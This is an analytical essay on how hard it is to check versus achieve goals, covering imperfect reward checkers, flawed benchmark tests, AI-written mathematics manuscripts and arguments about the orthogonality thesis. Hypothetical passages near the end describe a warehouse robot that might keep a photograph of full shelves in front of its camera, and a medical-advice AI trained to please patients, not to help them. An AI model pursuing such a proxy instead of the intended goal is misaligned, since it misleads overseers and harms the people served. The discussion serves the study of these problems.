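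The fifth condition matters more than Wei's examples suggest. Finding a secret encryption key meets the first four conditions, but a wrong guess doesn't help choose the next one. Wei says that trainers can make up for the lack of a ranking by averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems, but this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the planning problem where only one policy in about a million wins the large prize, training would get almost no useful signal until it happened to find that policy.

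One can test the law on problems designed to be easy to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) tested nine models on 113 mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Of the ten problems that people had already solved, the weakest model solved one and the strongest, a version of GPT 5.6 Sol, solved seven. Three models also solved problems that nobody had solved before, and experts confirmed the solutions. So easy checking hasn't yet been enough for even the strongest model to solve every problem that people have solved, though the range of scores fits Wei's prediction of rapid progress. This is only an indirect test, because the law is about training and the models mostly had a single attempt at each problem.

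Checking can also limit the speed of training. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the expensive chips that run the model sat nearly idle while ordinary processors checked each step of its proofs. More processors would help, because many proofs can be checked in parallel, but the checks would still take computing power.

A model that has to check its own answers may soon stop improving. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, and the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, so the models were less likely to find a correct one in a large number of attempts.

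### What the law implies about goals

If verifier's law is roughly true, developers can more easily train an AI to pursue goals that can be checked quickly and reliably. For example, they could train a factory controller on a count of paperclips. They would have more trouble training an AI to "improve people's health over the next thirty years", because each attempt would take thirty years to score.

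An agent could still have the second goal. People have it, and nobody trained them on millions of scored attempts. A developer might build an agent by another method, such as training it to imitate people or writing the goal into a planner. The studies here compare existing models, mostly on short questions with known answers, and none tests whether a model could hold a goal it can't check. Supporting Christiano's suggestion that powerful agents may be able to supervise only some goals would require evidence about how such agents retrain themselves.

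Training a system on a goal also doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt it. The reward depends on the program's verdict, which may differ from what the developer wanted. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a checkable reward as "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". The study trained agents for travel, banking and office work with a program that blocked actions against company rules. In 26 of the 71 training runs that completed the task but apparently broke a rule, the agent had done nothing illegitimate, and the program had refused actions that the task required.

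### When the checker is wrong

A checker can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both errors as noise in the reward and proposes ways to correct for them. Accepting wrong answers does more damage on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the rewarded answers are right. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 17% of them are.

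Automatic judges of computer-use tasks, such as booking a flight on a website, have often marked failed attempts as successes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that one widely used judge, WebVoyager, accepted at least 45% of failed attempts and another, WebJudge, at least 22%. The paper's own judge reduced the rate to near zero and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Replacing the models inside the older judges with better ones helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the new judge's design.

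The opposite error affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and tests decide whether it has fixed the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were errors in checking. That is about one in six of all 500 problems, even if the other 362 have no flaws. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

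AI systems make the same mistake when they write the tests. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks, including some from SWE-bench Verified, and ran the checkers on 4,993 solutions that the models hadn't seen. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. The weakest model's checkers accepted 21.1% of valid solutions.

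Much of the apparent skill at rejecting came from checkers that rejected everything. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, these checkers produced about nine in ten false rejections. In one banking task, Astra listed the operations a solution could use but left out a harmless query that the rules allowed. Its checker then rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra had tried to test the checker on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the query, and the test never finished.

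The producer needs only one solution, but the checker has to allow for every solution the task permits, as with Wentworth's halting program. Christiano's advice to accept only answers that are easy to check works if the person doing the task knows what the checker will accept. The flawed tests enforced restrictions that were not in the instructions, so a model could follow the instructions exactly and still fail.

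Official checkers also have faults. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of errors in the original scoring. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those 37, the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. *Veritas* (2026) also found that Terminal-Bench's official checkers more often accept wrong solutions, while checkers written by AI mainly reject right ones.

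### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians often need months or years to review a major result.

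Some of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, the software that verified Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such proofs. OpenAI says some of the others may contain errors. A company representative told the website Retraction Watch that about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

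Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the error in the withdrawn papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

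The manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination, a claim that also needs checking.

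A plausible manuscript is easier to produce than a correct proof, and outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI's model succeeds because the company hasn't published the problems that the model failed to solve, although Sutherland has urged it to. These are reasons not to conclude that proofs are now easier to produce than to check. In one case, the company did report separate times for producing and checking a proof. Its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalize and verify.

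Only part of those 17 hours was checking. Before the software can check anything, someone has to translate the argument into Lean and fill in every step the manuscript leaves out, which is also a kind of producing. A person then has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because the software checks only the statement it receives.

Mathematicians also can't use Lean to determine which results matter. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of a machine that learns to generate theorems, and proves that in this model even a perfect proof checker doesn't reveal which true statements are valuable. Even if OpenAI supplied a Lean proof for each of the 722 manuscripts, mathematicians would still have to decide which ones to read.

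## What each kind of hardness does to arguments about orthogonality

Arguments about the orthogonality thesis often treat a goal's difficulty as a single quantity. Most researchers who grade AI agents by the complexity of their goals do the same, measuring how hard the goals are to achieve. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, considers how many steps a plan needs, how the agent has to divide it into subtasks, and how many objectives the agent has to balance. It gives the example that turning off a light is easier than excelling in a medical board exam. Both goals are easy to check, since one can look at the light and the exam has an answer key.

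*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of goal complexity and matches the simplest goals with P and some harder ones with NP. But every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short proof that a program can check quickly, so matching these harder goals with NP assumes they are easy to check.

### Two questions and four kinds of goal

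If we ask separately whether a goal is easy to check and whether it is easy to achieve, there are four possibilities:

| | Easy to achieve | Hard to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Put 10,000 paperclips in a warehouse | Find the two 1,000-digit primes that make a given product |
| Hard to check | Produce a long string with no short description | Write the longest-running program of at most n characters that eventually stops |

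This classification is an inference from the results on checking and planning, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky uses it. The first three examples are familiar. Anyone can count paperclips or multiply two primes. Anyone can also flip a coin to produce a string that almost certainly has no short description, although nobody can prove that a particular long string has none.

The fourth goal is hard in both ways. Suppose a machine could produce, for every n, the longest-running program of at most n characters that eventually stops. To find out whether another program within that limit ever stops, we could run the two side by side. If the other program was still running when the first one stopped, it would never stop. The machine would therefore let us solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A machine that could only recognize the longest-running program would be just as powerful,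 because we could give it every program of at most n characters, one at a time, until it accepted one.

The table covers outcome scoring and optimization but leaves out policy evaluation, which can be easy even when outcome scoring is hard. In the random string example, we can calculate in advance that the policy of tossing a coin will almost certainly succeed.

### Three tasks in the SHA-512 goal

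Yudkowsky's example of an "exceptionally intractable" goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's digitized quantum state zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns a file into a string of 512 bits, called its hash. Yudkowsky says we couldn't work out how to achieve this goal even if aliens paid us. But the goal involves at least three tasks, which differ enormously in difficulty, and he doesn't separate them.

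The first is to hash a given file. A laptop can hash a gigabyte in a few seconds, and the work grows in proportion to the file's length. Outcome scoring starts from a full description of what happened, and given that description, scoring this goal would be a routine calculation.

The second task is to find a file whose hash is zero. NIST, the US agency that publishes the standard, calls it computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given hash. Nobody has proved this, but the best known method is essentially trial and error. Each additional zero bit required at the start of the hash halves the chance that a new file will work, so finding a hash that starts with k zeros takes about 2^k tries. For all 512 bits, that is about 10^154 tries.

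The third task is to read the quantum state of the universe. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why we can't do this, but we can infer some reasons from textbook physics. Measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, and we have only one copy of the universe, which doesn't provide enough information to reconstruct its state. We also couldn't store the result. Writing down the general state of just 300 particles with two settings each would take 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem is a lack of information and storage.

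An agent with this goal would also have to steer the universe into a suitable state. According to NIST, any change to a message will very probably change its hash, so moving a speck of dust would produce a new, unrelated hash. As far as anyone can tell, each new state has a 1 in 2^512 chance of a zero hash, whatever the agent does. The agent might try to keep the universe changing for as long as possible to get more chances, but otherwise it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

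### As many zeros as the budget allows

Suppose we keep the second task and drop the third. The agent now wants to produce a file whose hash starts with as many zero bits as possible. It can try one file after another and keep the best.

| Number of tries | Zero bits it can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 20 |
| 1 billion | about 30 |
| 1 trillion | about 40 |
| 3 × 10^20 | about 68 |
| 10^154 | all 512 |

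Doubling the agent's computing gains it about one more zero, and multiplying it by a thousand gains about ten. The agent will never get all 512, but it has something useful to do with any amount of computing, and it can tell which of its files is best.

Bitcoin miners already run searches like this for money. They look for data whose hash starts with enough zeros, using SHA-256, a shorter relative of SHA-512. *Equihash*, a paper about such puzzles, reports that a miner needed about 2^68 tries on average (the fourth row of the table) when the reward was 25 bitcoins. Anyone can verify a successful search by computing a single hash, according to the Bitcoin Wiki.

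The miners are in the same position as Yudkowsky's agent that works for pay. An agent that wanted zeros for their own sake could run the same program on the same machines and expect the same number of zeros. Applying his test to miners is an inference, but it relies only on his premise that the calculation doesn't depend on why anyone wants the result.

Intelligence makes surprisingly little difference here. Unless an agent finds a weakness in SHA-512, it has no better method than trying files. A brilliant agent would therefore do about as well as a dull one with the same hardware, though the brilliant one would probably acquire more hardware.

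### Wanting what nobody can achieve

One argument against orthogonality is that nobody can optimize some goal G, so no intelligent agent can have it. This confuses having a goal with achieving it. Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi forever has a goal it will never finish, and Armstrong explicitly allows impossible goals, so published versions of the thesis already reject the inference. The agent that wants zeros is another counterexample, because its goal explains everything it does even though it cannot get close to the best possible score.

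Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals doesn't necessarily strengthen the argument, because such a definition doesn't have to demand the best possible result. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a capable agent by comparing its success rate with that of the best possible policy, for goals up to some level of complexity. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time and the tolerance is 10%, the agent has to achieve it at least 54% of the time, so an agent that fails 46% of the time can count as highly capable.

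This standard gives odd results for very hard goals, because the best possible policy may be one that nobody could find. For example, there are 2^600 files of 600 bits and only 2^512 possible SHA-512 hashes. If SHA-512 behaves like a random function, about 2^88 of those files have a hash of zero. The best policy for getting a zero hash is to print one of them, which succeeds every time, and every agent we could build falls far short of that. But if the goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even the best possible policy always fails, so every agent meets the standard, including one that does nothing.

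The 600-bit files also show that "nobody can find a way to achieve G" is different from "no possible agent achieves G". An agent that happened to have one of these files in its memory could achieve a zero hash instantly. Nobody knows how to build that agent, but it would be a possible design, and the weak form of the thesis is only about which designs are possible. This is another inference, based on the fact that hardness results don't apply to single instances. Having the file wouldn't help the agent that wants zeros to beat a paid one, since we could imagine giving the same file to both.

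A better objection is that we need some way to distinguish an agent that wants G and always fails from an agent that doesn't want G at all. For zeros this is easy, because we can give the agent a bigger budget and see whether it finds more. For the even-and-odd apples there are no partial successes, so we would have to rely on how the agent works inside or on what it tries. Armstrong's agent that wants to disprove modus ponens would at least search for a contradiction in classical logic.

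### Choosing without a reliable check

A more serious argument is that nobody can check G, so no agent can have it. Bostrom thinks an agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions. A natural inference is that the agent must be able to compare at least some of its options by how well they serve the goal. Armstrong seems to have had something similar in mind when he excluded goals that take years to check. He considered it obvious that an agent with such a goal couldn't function as an intelligent being.

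But an agent can often compare its options without being able to check results exactly, or at all:

- An agent that wants a string with no short description can't check any string it makes. It can still work out that tossing a coin is a much better policy than printing zeros.
- An agent that wants the longest-running program can't recognize the champion. But it can prove that one counting loop stops after a million steps and another after a billion, and prefer the second. It can keep improving in this way, without ever knowing how far it is from the best.
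- The van's dispatcher can't always calculate a rule's exact chance of success, but she can compare rules by simulation and use the one that does best.

In all three cases, a rough estimate is enough. If an agent chooses between two options 1,000 times and its estimate favours the better one 60% of the time, it will make about 600 good choices, compared with about 500 if it tossed a coin.

An estimate can't help an agent choose if it is the same for every option. An agent that wants the universe's quantum state to have a zero hash can easily estimate its chances, but they are 1 in 2^512 for almost everything it might do. The argument from checking is therefore sound, or very nearly sound, for this goal. It fails for most goals that people find hard to check. For example, it may take thirty years to find out whether a health programme has worked, but we can already predict that people with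 lower blood pressure will have fewer strokes. These conclusions about the argument are also inferences, and Armstrong doesn't discuss how far an estimate could replace a check.

Estimates that are wrong in a consistent direction raise a harder problem. The warehouse robot that judges its shelves by the camera image might have the goal of filling the shelves or of making the image show full shelves. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the robot discovers a photograph of full shelves in front of the lens. It will then remove the photograph if its goal is to fill the shelves, and leave it there if its goal is to make the image show full ones. If the robot could never get evidence that the image was wrong, it would act the same way with either goal, and we could only tell which one it had from its internal design.

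The argument from checking doesn't exclude goals just because they are hard to check, but it gives us a reason to ask whether an agent is pursuing the goal itself or only the estimate, which can be hard to tell.

### The same hard planning problem for every goal

Another argument is that planning is intractable, so orthogonality fails. The theorems on POMDPs and succinct domains do show that finding a good plan can be intractable or even impossible in general. But they hold even when anyone can see at a glance whether the agent has reached its goal, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from what the goal is. We can make this more precise by changing the goal in one of these problems:

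1. Take a hard family of planning problems in which the agent succeeds if it reaches a particular state.
2. Suppose that reaching this state opens a crate of paperclips, and that there is no other way to get any. Getting paperclips is now hard.
3. Replace the paperclips with staples, or with medicine for sick children. Every probability stays the same, so the problem is exactly as hard as before.
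4. Now replace the whole domain with a button that opens the crate. Getting any of these things is now trivial.

This argument is also an inference, though it relies on published theorems. It implies that whether a goal is tractable depends on the surroundings. Making paperclips is tractable on Earth because Earth has plenty of factories and wire. It would be intractable in a world where somebody had locked all the metal behind a code that nobody could break.

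If intractable planning prevented agents from having goals, it would rule out nearly every goal, including ones people obviously have. A family planning a holiday is uncertain about the weather, the traffic and the children's moods, and will never find the best possible plan, but it still wants a nice holiday.

The difficulty of choosing the best action counts somewhat against the view that having a goal means always choosing that action, since no real agent could do so in a complicated world. But this applies as much to an agent that wants human welfare as to one that wants paperclips.

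A critic could reply that some goals require more planning than others in the real world. For example, a paperclip maximizer has one more thing to plan than an agent that hoards resources for their own sake. Arbital's article on instrumental goals argues that one extra target shouldn't usually add much planning. This is plausible for typical goals, but no planning theorem proves it.

The tractability clause allows some goals to be harder than others. To refute the strong form, a critic would have to show that a goal is harder for an agent that wants it for its own sake than for an agent that is paid to achieve it. The planning theorems can't show this. The standard definition of a POMDP includes rewards but doesn't specify why the agent wants them, so both agents face the same planning problem, with the same complexity.

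### What training is likely to produce

Training may well fail to produce agents with many goals because those goals are hard to check. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals are possible, not which ones arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls the claim about possibility "logical orthogonality" and the claim about what training and competition will produce "empirical orthogonality".

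*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses a different argument about origins to object to the thesis itself. It says the thesis assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which classical decision theory takes for granted. In living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is good evidence about how animals came to have their values, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent with other values is impossible, especially if the agent didn't evolve.

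The two claims are easy to confuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll on what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and goals. Fourteen of the 16 respondents chose the option that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. These polls are tiny, and the paper acknowledges that some people may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". But if even a large minority think the thesis says that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, evidence about training will seem to them to refute it.

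The argument about training fits into a distinction Armstrong draws in his draft between two ways orthogonality might fail for the superintelligent AIs that people could build. *Convergence* is the claim that they would all have one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness* is the weaker claim that there are some goals none of them could have. He argues that convergence is very unlikely, because people who wanted an AI to have a particular goal would do everything they could to stop it from drifting towards another. He admits that this argument works less well against incompleteness.

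Goals that are hard to check seem good candidates for the missing ones, though Armstrong doesn't say so. His argument depends on builders noticing when an AI's goal is drifting. If they can't check G, they may not be able to tell an AI that pursues G from one that pursues a similar goal, and in that case their determination won't help.

Even as a prediction, though, "training won't produce G" is too strong. Suppose a company trains an AI to give good medical advice, but can only check whether patients like the advice. An AI that wants patients to be healthy and an AI that wants them to be pleased might earn the same reward. If so, training favors neither, and the result will depend on things such as which goal is easier to learn or which one the AI had already picked up from earlier training. If patients sometimes dislike good advice, the AI that wants to please them will earn more, and the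 prediction becomes more plausible. So when G is hard to check, we can conclude only that we can't rely on training to produce it.

Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but an animal can't count its great-grandchildren. The goals that evolved are mostly ones an animal can check for itself within minutes or hours, such as relief from hunger. Yet some people do want great-grandchildren, and plan for a future they will never see. So goals that are hard to check may be rarer than others but still possible.

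### Whether the tractability clause empties the thesis

Defenders of orthogonality can also misuse hardness. Whenever a critic names a goal that no intelligent agent seems able to pursue, a defender can reply that the goal is intractable and so the thesis doesn't apply. If defenders can dismiss every counterexample this way, the thesis has little content.

A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a LessWrong essay, argues that some goals don't fit into a simple model of the world, and that this kills the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead". A defender can answer that the commenter is right about simple minds, as Bostrom already concedes in his caveat about memory, but that the thesis is mostly interesting as a claim about intelligent ones. It would be less honest to answer that such goals are intractable for simple minds, because Yudkowsky uses "tractable" only for the problem of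 finding external actions that achieve external goals, not for the difficulty of understanding a goal.

Whether the clause makes the thesis empty depends on what the clause does. One possibility is that it *excludes* goals, so that the thesis applies only to tractable ones. The weak form invites this reading, because it starts from the premise that making paperclips is tractable. But it is hard to find a definition of "tractable" that leaves a substantial thesis:

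- If a tractable goal is one that an agent can achieve efficiently in any surroundings, the argument about the crate shows that hardly any goals are tractable. The thesis would apply to almost nothing.
- If a tractable goal is one that some intelligent agent can pursue effectively, the thesis says that intelligent agents can pursue the goals that intelligent agents can pursue.
- If a tractable goal is one that people could make good progress on in the real world, the thesis does say something. It applies to paperclips and solar panels, but it may not apply to goals that are hard to check.

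The third definition is the most reasonable, but it affects the two conclusions that Yudkowsky most wants to draw from orthogonality. He says the thesis matters because it is a premise in the arguments that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that it is possible to fail and get an AI that doesn't become nice by itself. If being nice is hard to check, and the clause excludes goals that are hard to check, the thesis no longer supports the first conclusion. It still supports the second, which requires only one goal that is tractable and not nice, such as making paperclips.

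Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He says that the possible designs include nice AIs only to the extent that a person offered a billion dollars to treat somebody nicely could explain how to do it. He doesn't go on to conclude that the clause might protect one of his two arguments better than the other.

Alternatively, the clause may compare agents and exclude nothing. On this reading, an agent that wants a goal for its own sake can do as well as one that is paid to achieve it, however hard the goal is. This is closer to Yudkowsky's wording of the strong form, and it makes definite predictions about hard goals. It implies, for example, that an agent that wants zero bits can find as many as a miner with the same hardware. If every possible agent that wanted zeros got only 30 where a paid one got 40, the strong form would be false, because wanting zeros would have cut the agent's effective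 computing power by a factor of 1,000.

On this reading, the thesis is empty only for goals where no agent can do better than any other. Two agents that want the number of apples to be both even and odd will do equally badly, so the strong form is trivially true of them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls the thesis "so weak it has almost no practical relevance", which is a reasonable complaint about the weak form. The strong form is a much bolder claim, because it would be false if wanting paperclips made an agent even slightly worse at getting them.

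There may be little evidence for bold claims about goals that are hard to check, because somebody has to score the two agents' results to compare them. When the goal is to find an input whose hash has many zero bits, scoring takes one hash for each agent. But if we paid one AI to design a programme to improve people's health, and another designed one because it cared about their health, we might have to wait thirty years to find out which programme had done better.
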